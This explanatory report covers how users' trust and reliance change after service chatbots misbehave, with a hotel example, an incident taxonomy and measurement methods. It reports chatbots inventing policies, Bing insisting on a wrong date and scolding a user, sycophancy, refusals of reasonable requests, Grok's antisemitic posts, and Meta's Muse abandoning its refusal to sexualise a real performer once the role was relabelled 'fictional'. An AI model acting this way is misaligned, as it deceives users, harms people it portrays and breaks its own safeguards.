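# User trust and reliance after unpredictable chatbot behaviour

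## Trust, reliance and why chatbots behave unpredictably

A chatbot is a computer program that people write or speak to in ordinary language. Companies and public bodies use service chatbots to answer customers' questions, such as where a parcel is, how to renew a permit or what a tariff includes. Sometimes the replies go wrong unexpectedly. A chatbot may contradict what it told the same customer a day earlier, quote a rule that does not exist, or answer a polite question rudely. Some customers then leave, some carry on as if nothing had happened, and some can no longer tell which answers to believe. Research on these reactions draws on psychology, management and the study of automation. Much of it depends on the difference between trust and reliance, which people tend to blur in everyday speech.

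A hypothetical hotel has a chat assistant on its website that answers 1,000 questions a week, one in each conversation. Of these answers, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. The wrong ones might give an old closing time for the pool or mention a free cancellation that the hotel does not offer. Each guest sees only one answer, and nothing on it shows whether it is correct.

### Trust

Rousseau and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, compared how several disciplines use the word "trust". They defined it as a psychological state in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because they expect good things of someone else's intentions or behaviour, and later researchers widely adopted this definition. Vulnerability is central to it, and the stakes vary. A hotel guest who asks whether the bar has live music risks a dull evening, but one who cancels a booking because they were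 told it was refundable could lose the price of the room.

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed that people at work trust someone based on that person's ability (skill in a particular domain), benevolence (wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable). Someone can have one of these qualities without the others, and ability is specific to a task, so a manager may trust an analyst with the figures but not with an important client. Mayer and colleagues also argued that predictability is not the same as trust. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict his reaction, but that does not make them willing to tell him bad news. By the same reasoning, making a hotel's assistant consistent does not by itself give guests a reason to trust it,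 because it could be consistently unhelpful.

Their model describes trust in someone who appears to act by choice, so it fits software poorly. Later researchers adapted it. Følstad, Law and van As (2024) recount in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* that trust in technology typically means a user's willingness to depend on it, and that this trust grows out of how functional, reliable and supportive the technology seems. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, pointed out that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people may attribute motives to a machine with human features such as speech. Benevolence and integrity therefore still matter. A guest can separately doubt whether the assistant is capable and dependable (performance trust) and whether it is honest and well-meaning (moral trust). A wrong closing time for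 the pool mostly damages performance trust. If the assistant steers guests towards an expensive room without mentioning the cheaper one, it damages moral trust, and guests will presumably become suspicious of the hotel too.

### Reliance

Reliance is behaviour, such as when the guest accepts the answer, acts on it, or comes back with another question. Lee and See argued that beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. They defined trust as the attitude, which differs slightly from definitions that treat it as an intention. They did so because workload and self-confidence also affect what people intend and do, and a definition of trust that includes behaviour makes those influences hard to separate from trust.

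Trust does not always lead to reliance. Lee and See give the case of operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system they do not trust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students about explanations from people and from AI. One student called AI "terrible at math" but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the researchers did not observe the students' habits directly. Still, a hotel guest who can only ask a chatbot at midnight because nobody is at the front desk is in a similar position.

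Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature that correlates trust in automation with actual dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested AI advisers that differed in warmth and in how far they tailored their replies to the user. In every version, 38–44% of participants changed their decision from approval to rejection after talking to the AI. Among the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and the effect was modest. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, task complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI system without changing how much they trusted it.

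If a hotel surveys its guests after a week of embarrassing chatbot answers and finds that trust has fallen, it learns something about their attitude but little about whether they will act on the chatbot's answers the following week.

### Overreliance, underreliance and calibration

The terms for misplaced reliance come from work on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without regard to the consequences for the people involved. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. They also describe disuse in paper mills, where some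 operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse to false alarms, which teach people to ignore true alarms as well. One absurd answer from a chatbot might similarly lead users to disregard its sound answers.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "overreliance" for accepting wrong advice and "underreliance" for rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. If the hotel's guests accept everything, they get the right answer 900 times in 1,000, but they do so without distinguishing right advice from wrong, and they follow all 100 wrong answers too. Raees and Papangelis warn that an accurate system can produce this kind of high reliance, which is mere compliance. They found few studies that measured appropriate reliance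 through what people did. Their searches returned 729 results, and 22 such papers remained after screening.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe "resolution", which is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. If the hotel assistant's accuracy fell by a third and guests' trust barely changed, resolution would be poor. Their third concept, "specificity", matters more for chatbots. If the assistant gets nine answers in ten right, a guest who expects that accuracy is well calibrated to the assistant as a whole. But this helps her little if the assistant is rarely wrong about breakfast times and often wrong about refunds. She needs high trust in the breakfast answers and low trust in the refund answers (functional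 specificity), and to revise both when the assistant gets better or worse (temporal specificity).

To be usefully calibrated, guests' trust must therefore match the assistant's reliability on each kind of question as well as on average. The operator may not welcome this, because better-calibrated guests will use the assistant less if its refund answers are bad enough.

### Approved answers and generated answers

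An intent-based chatbot works from a fixed list of possible customer requests, called intents, such as "change a booking" or "ask about parking". Software trained on examples assigns each message to one intent, and a rule returns the matching answer. Følstad and colleagues note that a large service chatbot may have several thousand intents, and that the design favours quality-assured answers. The chatbot fails when the software picks the wrong intent or misses one that is on the list. The customer then gets a sound answer to a question she did not ask, or a request to rephrase. In both cases the exchange cannot continue as she intended, which researchers call a conversational breakdown. She can usually see that something has gone wrong.

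A language-model chatbot composes its replies using a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) describes how such models infer a customer's needs from context, without a fixed list. They can handle questions the company didn't foresee, but they can also produce replies that break company policy and hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the information the model had. *LLM Hallucinations in Conversational AI for Customer Service* puts inconsistent output in the same category as wrong output. *Lighthouse* (2026), which concerns an assistant for exploring civil rights archives, describes the advantages that rule-based designs still have, which are predictable behaviour, explicit rules about what not to answer, and answers that people can trace to a source. An operator can combine the two approaches,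 for instance by letting a language model word the reply while confining it to approved documents, which reduces invention but doesn't eliminate it.

As late as 2024, Følstad and colleagues wrote that customer-service chatbots were "overwhelmingly" intent-based, and much of the experimental evidence on trust after a failure comes from chatbots of that kind. It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to generative chatbots, because experiments on obvious failures are weak evidence about failures that users may discover late or never. A hotel guest who reads "I did not understand that" knows at once that the chatbot has failed, while one who reads a confident, invented cancellation policy may not find out until she is at the front desk with money at stake, if she finds out at all.

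### Why the same question gets different replies

Suppose the hotel's assistant runs on a language model, and two guests ask it the same question but get different answers. Several things could cause this, alone or together.

One reason chatbots behave unpredictably is chance. The model writes one small piece of text at a time, each a word or part of a word. For every piece, it computes a score z for each candidate, turns the scores into probabilities, and uses them to draw one candidate at random. The usual formula is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is a setting called temperature. If two candidates score 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at T = 1 and about 88% at T = 0.5. Each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can make two replies diverge. Lowering the temperature makes replies repeat more often but does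 not make them true, so a hotel's chatbot could give every guest the same wrong closing time. Most interfaces hide this variation by showing only one reply. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) had to build a display of ten replies to a single prompt before it could study how people react to the variation.

Wording also affects the answer, because the model works from the exact text it receives. "Can I leave my bags after checkout?" and "what happens to luggage at noon" express the same need but may get different answers.

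In a long conversation, the earlier exchanges form part of the input, so an early mistake or odd joke can affect later replies. The system may also cut or condense the oldest parts when the text grows too long. The customer's insistence can influence the replies too. *Lighthouse* describes sycophancy, here the tendency of these chatbots to agree too readily with users who are wrong, and notes that researchers often attribute it to biases in the human feedback used in training. The invented hotel avoids most of these problems because each conversation contains only one question, but they can affect a chatbot that helps someone dispute a bill over forty messages.

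The operator adds instructions that customers do not see, often called a system prompt. These might set the assistant's name and tone and list topics to avoid. Changing one line can alter the answers every customer gets. The model itself may also change. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) lists silent model updates and new content policies among the outside decisions that change a user's experience without the user knowing. An operator that rents its model from another company may know almost as little about these changes as the user does.

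### Where the automation framework strains

Researchers developed the ideas of misuse, disuse and calibration mainly for machines with bounded jobs. Someone can measure, for example, whether an autopilot holds its course. Fabes and colleagues argue that chatbots don't fit this framework because their tasks are open-ended and because chatbots with memory adapt to the person using them. By the 500th exchange, such a chatbot behaves noticeably differently than it did at the tenth, partly because of how the person has used it. The paper is a theoretical proposal with no new data, but the problem it raises is real. Reliability can only be expressed as a number for a fixed set of tasks. The hotel's 90% describes one week's mix of questions, and a week with more refund disputes could give a different figure even if the software stayed the same.

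Fluent wording also makes a chatbot's errors harder to notice. Lee and See quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sounds, smells and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable once computers took those signs away. Chatbot users have few such signs to begin with, since an invented cancellation policy reads as smoothly as the real one. *Lighthouse* cites cognitive scientists who argue that natural conversation itself leads people to trust chatbots more than they should, by encouraging them to see chatbots as human.

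Fluency alone does not determine whether people rely on a chatbot, however. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 young adults in Sweden and Norway who used My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks. Most liked its conversational manner and found it helpful for everyday suggestions, but many of the same people would not rely on it for scientific or checkable facts because it gave no sources. Over the month, some grew more at ease with it and others more critical. These users were already choosing which questions to bring to the chatbot, as functional specificity requires, but they chose by what was at stake and whether they could check the answer. The study recorded their impressions and did not score the chatbot's replies, so it cannot show whether the answers they accepted were accurate.

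## Identifying what kind of failure occurred

A complaint that a hotel's chatbot "went wrong" could mean several things. It might have given a guest the wrong closing time for the pool, or two different times in one conversation. It might have insulted her, or started speaking as a character the hotel never intended. A wrong time mostly reduces performance trust, but an insult affects moral trust, because the guest starts to wonder how the assistant, and the hotel behind it, regard her. Correcting the pool's hours would do nothing for the insulted guest, so the operator should identify which failure occurred before deciding what to repair.

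### Sorting an incident

The operator should begin with the whole conversation, because a screenshot on social media often leaves out what the user asked for. The record should also show who wrote the reply. Meta launched an AI agent called Muse in September 2026. Pearl (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*, reported that Meta had tried passing some of Muse's tasks to people. One of them reportedly behaved in a racist way, which no change to the model would have prevented.

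Once it is clear that the chatbot wrote the reply, the operator can classify most incidents by asking four questions in order. The first "yes" determines the kind of failure.

| Question about the reply | Kind of failure | Belief mainly at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Would it still insult, threaten or demean someone if a neutral voice delivered it? | Offensive reply | Moral trust |
| Does the trouble come from the character the chatbot plays, or from feelings and opinions it professes? | Persona reply | Moral trust if the character seems to have aims of its own; performance trust if it merely gets in the way |
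| Does it contradict something the chatbot told the same user, or make no sense as an answer? | Erratic reply | Performance trust, across many kinds of question |
| Is it false, irrelevant or missing? | Plain error | Performance trust, mostly for that kind of question |

The order matters because an offensive reply is often also false. An operator who classifies it as an error will correct the false claim and overlook the offence.

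Rewriting a reply in flat prose can show whether the chatbot's persona or the content of the reply caused the offence. Suppose a hotel gives its assistant a pirate persona, and it tells a guest that there are no towels left for a scurvy dog like her. The flat version, "There are no towels left", is inoffensive, so the persona caused the problem. If the assistant tells her that guests from her country steal towels, the reply is offensive in any voice, so the problem is its content.

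The kind of failure describes what the user experienced, and the operator should record the cause separately. For example, random variation might lead the assistant to give two guests different closing times. One guest received a wrong time and the other experienced no failure, unless they compare answers and notice the difference.

### What ordinary people count as bad behaviour

In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts. The interviews began with general questions about language models, followed by seven mock conversations, each showing an AI breaking a different moral norm. Participants said whether the behaviour was good or bad, and why.

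Their verdicts varied. Twenty-five of the 28 called it bad when an AI urged someone who needed help with a paper to embrace chaos, arguing that "logical consistency is a prison". Twenty-one said the same of an AI that locked a worker out of leisure functions for 48 hours to meet a deadline, but only 16 did of one that belittled a person who had asked for a confidence boost after a rough day. When an AI revealed that it had been using someone's chat history to improve itself and raise profits, just six called it bad and 15 had mixed feelings.

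Two complaints recurred in nearly all the scenarios. Banks calls them non-performance, where the AI did the job badly or did something else instead, and discordance, which is social friction such as rudeness, aggression or insincerity. Banks also distinguishes functional badness (a machine that is broken or unreliable) from moral badness (a machine that violates a norm), which roughly matches the division between performance trust and moral trust. These two kinds of badness can overlap, since a missing answer is a functional fault but becomes a moral one if the user takes it for a refusal.

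The sample was small and leaned liberal, one analyst coded the interviews, and participants had nothing at stake in the invented conversations they judged. They were also judging behaviour, so the figures do not measure how much trust users lose after each kind of failure.

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health difficulties who had suffered some negative psychological effect from using a chatbot. From 290 of the scenarios participants described, the researchers identified 19 harmful behaviours in four categories: harmful or inappropriate content, manipulation and psychological control, violations of trust and safety, and inappropriate delivery. The last category is useful to an operator because it separates the manner of a reply from its content. For example, one participant complained of a condescending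 tone towards the Mormon religion, which a reply can have even if all its facts are right.

Chandra and colleagues list 21 psychological impacts, including erosion of trust in the AI's capability and reliability and a tendency to withdraw from the technology altogether. Because everyone in their survey had come to some harm, it cannot show how often chatbots behave in these ways or how most users react. It does suggest that the kind of failure is a poor guide to how much harm an individual suffers. In the short composite stories they wrote from the responses, harmful suggestions made one user doubt the AI's reliability and caused physical harm to another, whose struggles with body image made her more vulnerable.

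### Plain errors, and errors that look like lies

A plain error can be mundane. One of Banks's interviewees asked a chatbot how to use jumper cables. It left out the correct way to connect them and didn't mention that one of the cars had to be running, but "it sounded really confident". Refusing a reasonable request is also a plain error, because the user doesn't get the help she came for. Such refusals can still do harm. A participant in the survey by Chandra and colleagues asked for techniques to reduce anxiety, and the chatbot refused without properly explaining why, which made the anxiety worse.

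An invented policy is harder to classify. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them asked customer support about it and received an email from "Sam", a bot. The email cited a policy that Cursor did not have. According to the technology site eWeek, it stated that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

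The story spread quickly among software developers. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, described reports of users cancelling their subscriptions and complaints that the company had not been open with them. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit and said the policy did not exist. *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, a summary on the news site Slashdot, adds that the company refunded the user who had raised the problem and began labelling AI-written support emails. The company traced the logouts to a bug that affected slow connections, and fixed it.

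To a customer this looked very much like a lie. The rule was specific and plausible, it would have pushed people with two computers towards paying twice, and it came under a human name. An operator can analyse a case like this more easily by asking, for each part of the reply, whether someone at the company chose it. No one at Cursor chose the device policy or decided to deceive customers about it, so that part is an error, and the company should look for its source in the software. The company did choose to send support emails under the name Sam without saying that software wrote them. Customers who objected to that had a moral complaint, which a more accurate bot would not have resolved.

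Customers cannot see who chose what, however, so the operator also has to consider how the reply looks to them. In one of Banks's scenarios, an AI planning a holiday in Hawaii invented a hotel inside a volcano and a species of flying dog. Fifteen of the 28 participants called this bad, and they mentioned hallucination (19 times) far more often than deception (7 times). In another, an AI offered a coin-flip game for an extra answer, with a donation to an "AI welfare charity" if the user lost. The AI won three times in a row. Twenty participants called this bad, and the most common complaint was trickery (20 mentions). The scenarios differ in several ways, but an obvious one is that only the coin-flipping AI seemed to gain from what it did.

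That suggests a working rule, though nobody seems to have tested it directly. If an invented statement would deprive the user of money or rights and benefit the company, the operator should assume that it has damaged moral trust, whatever caused the error. The same applies if the chatbot defended the statement when the user challenged it. A few of Banks's participants also objected to the holiday planner's manner when the user questioned it, and one compared it to gaslighting (making someone doubt their own perception of reality).

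When a chatbot invents a policy that favours the user, she has no reason to suspect anyone until she tries to use it. Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist, and the hotel's assistant might similarly promise a free cancellation. When the guest tries to cancel, her view of the hotel's honesty will probably depend on how the front desk treats her.

### Erratic and self-contradicting replies

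On 12 February 2023, a user asked the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine where the latest *Avatar* film was showing. According to Fortune (2023), Bing answered that the film was due out on 16 December 2022, "which is in the future", and gave the current date as 12 February 2023. It then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user cited the calendar on his phone, Bing suggested that the phone was faulty or had the wrong settings. It then scolded him, writing, according to a widely shared post, "You have not been a good user".

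This exchange contains two failures. The contradiction about the date damages performance trust more broadly than an ordinary mistake would. A guest who discovers one wrong pool time may still trust the assistant about breakfast. If it gives her two incompatible times, she knows that at least one is wrong but not which, and she has seen that its manner doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. The scolding damages moral trust because it treats a user who was right as if he had misbehaved.

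Banks's paper-writing scenario, which drew the most disapproval, mixed the two in the same way. Participants complained most about the AI's belligerence (36 mentions), since it pressed its odd advice on the user. They also complained that it had failed to do what the user asked (27) and that something was wrong with it (13), and one described it as "gone haywire". Many said they would stop using that model and find another.

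Within days, Microsoft published its explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. The company wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected users' tone. In a follow-up post, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and noted that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

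This explanation does not fit the *Avatar* exchange very well. Willison, a software developer who collected examples on his blog, describes Bing denying that the film was out, and confirming the correct date, within the first few messages. A limit of five exchanges would have cut the quarrel short but might not have prevented the contradiction. A company's general account of its chatbot's behaviour may therefore not explain a particular incident, so the operator should check the account against the record of that incident.

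Erratic replies can also be polite. One participant in the survey by Chandra and colleagues described a chatbot that kept apologising and giving entirely different answers to the same question. The researchers classed this as over-accommodating behaviour, a form of sycophancy.

### Offensive replies

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic messages. AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports that Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. It also called itself "MechaHitler". Some posts came without prompting from users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI paused Grok's replies that evening, and X deleted some of the posts.

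xAI later apologised and blamed an update that had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed up for 16 hours. The update, it explained, had brought back outdated instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI found that these lines had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its other values, and to echo hate speech already present in a thread. The company removed the code and said it would publish its new system prompt.

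Those instructions describe a persona, so the persona caused the offensive reply. The failure still counts as an offensive reply, because praise for Hitler is just as offensive in a neutral voice, but the cause matters for moral trust. xAI described the instructions as old code that had returned by accident. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed out that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". People who think the company wanted a provocative chatbot will judge it more harshly than people who think the old code returned by accident. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, called the update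 "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", which is a criticism of the conduct of whoever released it.

The delivery company DPD had a much milder case in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to trace a parcel. When the chatbot would not put him through to a person, he asked it for a joke and then for a poem about how bad it was. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the chatbot called itself useless and DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". It also swore when Beauchamp asked it to, despite having told him that it was not allowed to. The Independent's *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* reports that his screenshots drew more than a million views. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

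Beauchamp does not seem to have been offended. He wrote that he was "no closer to finding my parcel" but had enjoyed ten minutes with the chatbot. For him, the main failure was that the chatbot didn't give him the parcel information he needed, which happened before it swore. Most onlookers saw only the screenshots and weren't trying to find a parcel. An operator in DPD's position has to deal with both audiences. If it only stops the swearing, the next customer will still be unable to trace a parcel.

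The closest experimental evidence on whether swearing always reduces trust comes from robots. For *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025) filmed a wheeled robot with an arm as it bumped a table, knocked over a cup and dropped a pen. They edited the sound to make three versions of each mistake, in which the robot stayed silent, gave a mild exclamation such as "Oops", or swore. In the first study 76 American students watched all nine videos, and in the second 98 adults from across the United States did the same.

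In both groups, people rated the robot as warmer and more competent when it spoke than when it stayed silent, and swearing did not make it seem significantly less competent than a mild exclamation did. But swearing made people more uncomfortable, and they liked the robot better when it avoided swearing. Both differences disappeared among the students once the researchers left out the table-bumping videos, which included the one religious curse, but remained among the wider group of adults.

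In the third study, the robot handed gift bags to 52 people on a university campus and bumped into a table on the way. It then said nothing, "oops" or "dammit". It was relatable to 17% of people when it was silent, 65% after "oops" and 88% after "dammit", although the difference between the two words was not statistically significant. Ratings of friendliness, service and the overall experience did not differ significantly either. With only 17 or 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

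Swearing does not always make a machine seem less capable, at least to Americans watching a robot drop a pen. However, Shippy and colleagues did not measure trust, and their robot swore at its own mistake, which is different from swearing at a customer. They describe an earlier experiment in which a robot used insults, cheated or cursed during a card game. The insults and cheating left people with lasting negative feelings, while the cursing amused them. An operator should therefore consider whom the words were aimed at before considering how rude they were.

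Very few experiments isolate the effect of offensive chatbot replies. The ideal experiment would give two groups the same answers from the same chatbot, add insults for one group, and measure both kinds of trust and whether people acted on the answers. Banks's belittling scenario is close in subject, but every participant saw it and there was no polite version for comparison. Participants faulted that AI for the injury it caused (20 mentions) and also for non-performance (12), since it had not given the encouragement the user asked for. An insult may therefore reduce performance trust as well, but how much is unknown.

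### Replies that come from the persona

A chatbot's persona can cause a failure even when the reply is neither false nor abusive. In mild cases, the persona only makes the reply less helpful. One participant in the survey by Chandra and colleagues told a chatbot about a problem with a friend, and it dismissed the worry with relentless positivity. This is mostly a loss of performance trust, because the user didn't get the advice they came for.

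Bing's chatbot produced a stranger case in the same month as the *Avatar* exchange. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, found that in a long conversation it took on a second character called Sydney, which behaved like a "moody, manic-depressive teenager". The technology site GeekWire reports that the encounter unsettled Roose so deeply that he could not sleep afterwards. He had met a character with apparent moods behind what he thought was a search engine, not a factual error he could correct. That affects moral trust, because the user can no longer tell what the chatbot is trying to do. Microsoft's explanation about long sessions fits this case much better.

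Bing also insulted people that month. O'Brien, in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, warned that it might disparage a user's looks, threaten their reputation or compare them to Hitler. One chatbot can produce several kinds of failure within weeks, so the labels should describe individual incidents rather than whole products.

In the most troubling of the persona cases, the chatbot played a real person. *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026), published on 12 November, describes how Vanniall, an adult performer, tested Meta's Muse by posing as a fan, after hearing from fans that they practised talking to her with chatbots. Muse agreed to play Vanniall at a fan convention. It refused when she told it that the character should never say no to anything, and again when she suggested that it research what the real Vanniall would agree to, replying that her professional work did not amount to personal consent.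 But it was willing to play a "fictional" version who was indistinguishable from her, and with light prompting this character accepted and escalated every sexual advance. The scenario resembled a recent incident in which a fan grabbed the real Vanniall and tried to pull her towards the bathrooms.

Meta did not consider Muse's sexual content a malfunction. A month earlier, the Hungarian site PCWPlus had published *A Muse-zal lehet lucskos témákról is beszélgetni*, whose headline gave Meta's position that such conversations were perfectly all right. The failure was that Muse played a real woman who had not agreed to it. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026) also notes criticism of a feature that let users generate images of people with public Instagram accounts.

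The two refusals make the case worse for trust because they show that the software could produce the right objection. A user who sees it comply after a change of label has reason to doubt its other refusals too, which adds a loss of performance trust to the moral damage. The person harmed may not be the user. A real fan would have got what he asked for and might have rated the conversation highly, so for persona failures the incident record needs to include the people the chatbot portrayed as well as its users.

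## Checking whether users rely on the right answers

After the hotel manager learns that the assistant invented a cancellation policy, she still has to find out how guests have reacted. A trust survey is quick and cheap, but it cannot show which answers guests accept or whether those answers are true.

### Trust questionnaires and their limits

Most trust questionnaires ask people to rate a few statements. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four, each rated on a seven-point scale. "The AI can be trusted to provide reliable support" concerns performance trust, while "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind" concerns moral trust. A single score combining both cannot show which kind of trust fell, so a wrong pool time and an insult could produce the same score.

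The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust scores performance trust and moral trust separately, from 0 to 7, so it suits an operator who suspects that a reply has made users doubt the company's motives. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used this measure to study how people saw a chatbot that took sides in their personal conflicts. Other researchers borrow from the Trust in Automation scale, which dates from 2000 and so was not written for today's chatbots. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, five used that scale and four used other measures of perceived trust, which makes scores hard to compare across studies.

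Researchers test a trust questionnaire partly by checking whether people score a good system higher than a bad one. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), participants watched videos of self-driving cars and chatbots. The untrustworthy chatbot gave obviously wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown or that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A questionnaire that separates this chatbot from a truthful one might not detect a chatbot that invents a cancellation policy, because respondents might not know that the policy was invented.

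Middling scores are also hard to interpret. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment on security advice in which people rated a chatbot's trustworthiness from one to five. Seven people gave it a three. To interpret these scores, the researchers had to go through comments, chat logs and recordings of the participants' computer activity. They concluded that four of the seven had distrusted the advice and gone against it.

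Even a good questionnaire predicts behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's questionnaire scores with how often they followed an AI's recommendations, and found a moderate correlation of 0.425. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice. The hotel can still use a survey to find out whether guests feel differently about the assistant, if it ran the same survey before the incident.

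### Counting accepted answers

The hotel needs to know whether each answer was right and whether the guest accepted it. Suppose the assistant gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones a week, both before and after the incident.

| | Week before the incident | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 720 of 900 (80%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
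| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 180 | 360 |
| All reliance errors | 250 | 410 |

After the incident, guests trusted the assistant less and became 20 percentage points less willing to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. Overreliance fell slightly, from 70 cases to 50, but reliance as a whole got worse because guests now reject 360 right answers. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is still 10 points, so guests are no better at telling good answers from bad.

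This treats every error as equally harmful, but a false promise of a refund usually harms a guest more than an unnecessary question at the desk. After the incident, the hotel's guests avoided 20 wrong answers but also rejected 180 right ones. Their caution was worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That seems unlikely for pool times but quite possible for refunds.

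Counting errors has another weakness, because guests who accepted every answer would make only 100 errors, fewer than in either week. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) deals with this by separating people's general readiness to take advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Even people who can't spot errors do better by accepting more advice when the AI is much more accurate than they are, and by rejecting more when it is less accurate.

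*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates losses from relying on the AI too much or too little overall from losses from failing to tell which cases call for relying on it. It applies this distinction to an earlier experiment in which some people saw heatmaps explaining the AI's predictions and others learned how accurate the AI was. The two groups had similar losses from their overall level of reliance, but those who knew the AI's accuracy were better at telling when it would outperform a human. An acceptance rate alone would not have separated these two effects.

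*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the hotel's pattern in real data. People saw advice in several forms from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With one form, they followed right advice 67.8% of the time and wrong advice 56.2% of the time. With another, they followed right advice 77.4% of the time and wrong advice 64.6% of the time. The second form made people more willing to follow the AI in general but hardly changed their ability to tell when it was wrong. They still made more correct decisions with it because the AI was usually right, just as the hotel's guests would if they accepted more answers.

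Operators of a live service can rarely see directly whether a user accepted an answer. The hotel could ask an employee to mark the assistant's answers in a sample of conversations as right or wrong, then look for signs of what each guest did next, such as completing the booking, asking the same question again or ringing the front desk. These signs are imperfect. A guest who leaves the chat without replying may have believed the answer or given up, so containment is a poor measure of reliance. The hotel should also break the figures down by kind of question, because a fall in acceptance is desirable if it is limited to questions the assistant answers unreliably.

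### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Acceptance rates also leave out what the guest believed before she asked. If she already thought that the pool closed at nine and the assistant confirms it, her acceptance does not show that she relied on the assistant. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people give their own answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at the start and one of them was right, and they calculate two ratios:

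Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the user switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the user kept her own right answer ÷ all cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and a user who always knew when to listen would score 1 on each.

To apply these measures to the week before the incident, suppose every question had a yes-or-no answer and every guest guessed before seeing the chatbot's reply. Of the 900 guests who got a right answer, 600 had already guessed correctly and accepted the confirmation. The other 300 had guessed wrong, and 120 of them switched to the right answer, so RAIR is 120 ÷ 300, or 0.4. Of the 100 guests who got a wrong answer, 60 had guessed the same answer and accepted it. The other 40 had guessed correctly,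 and 30 of them kept their guess, so RSR is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

Guests still accepted 80% of the right answers (720), but most guests who needed correcting did not accept the correction. Of the 70 guests who accepted a wrong answer, only ten had held a correct belief beforehand.

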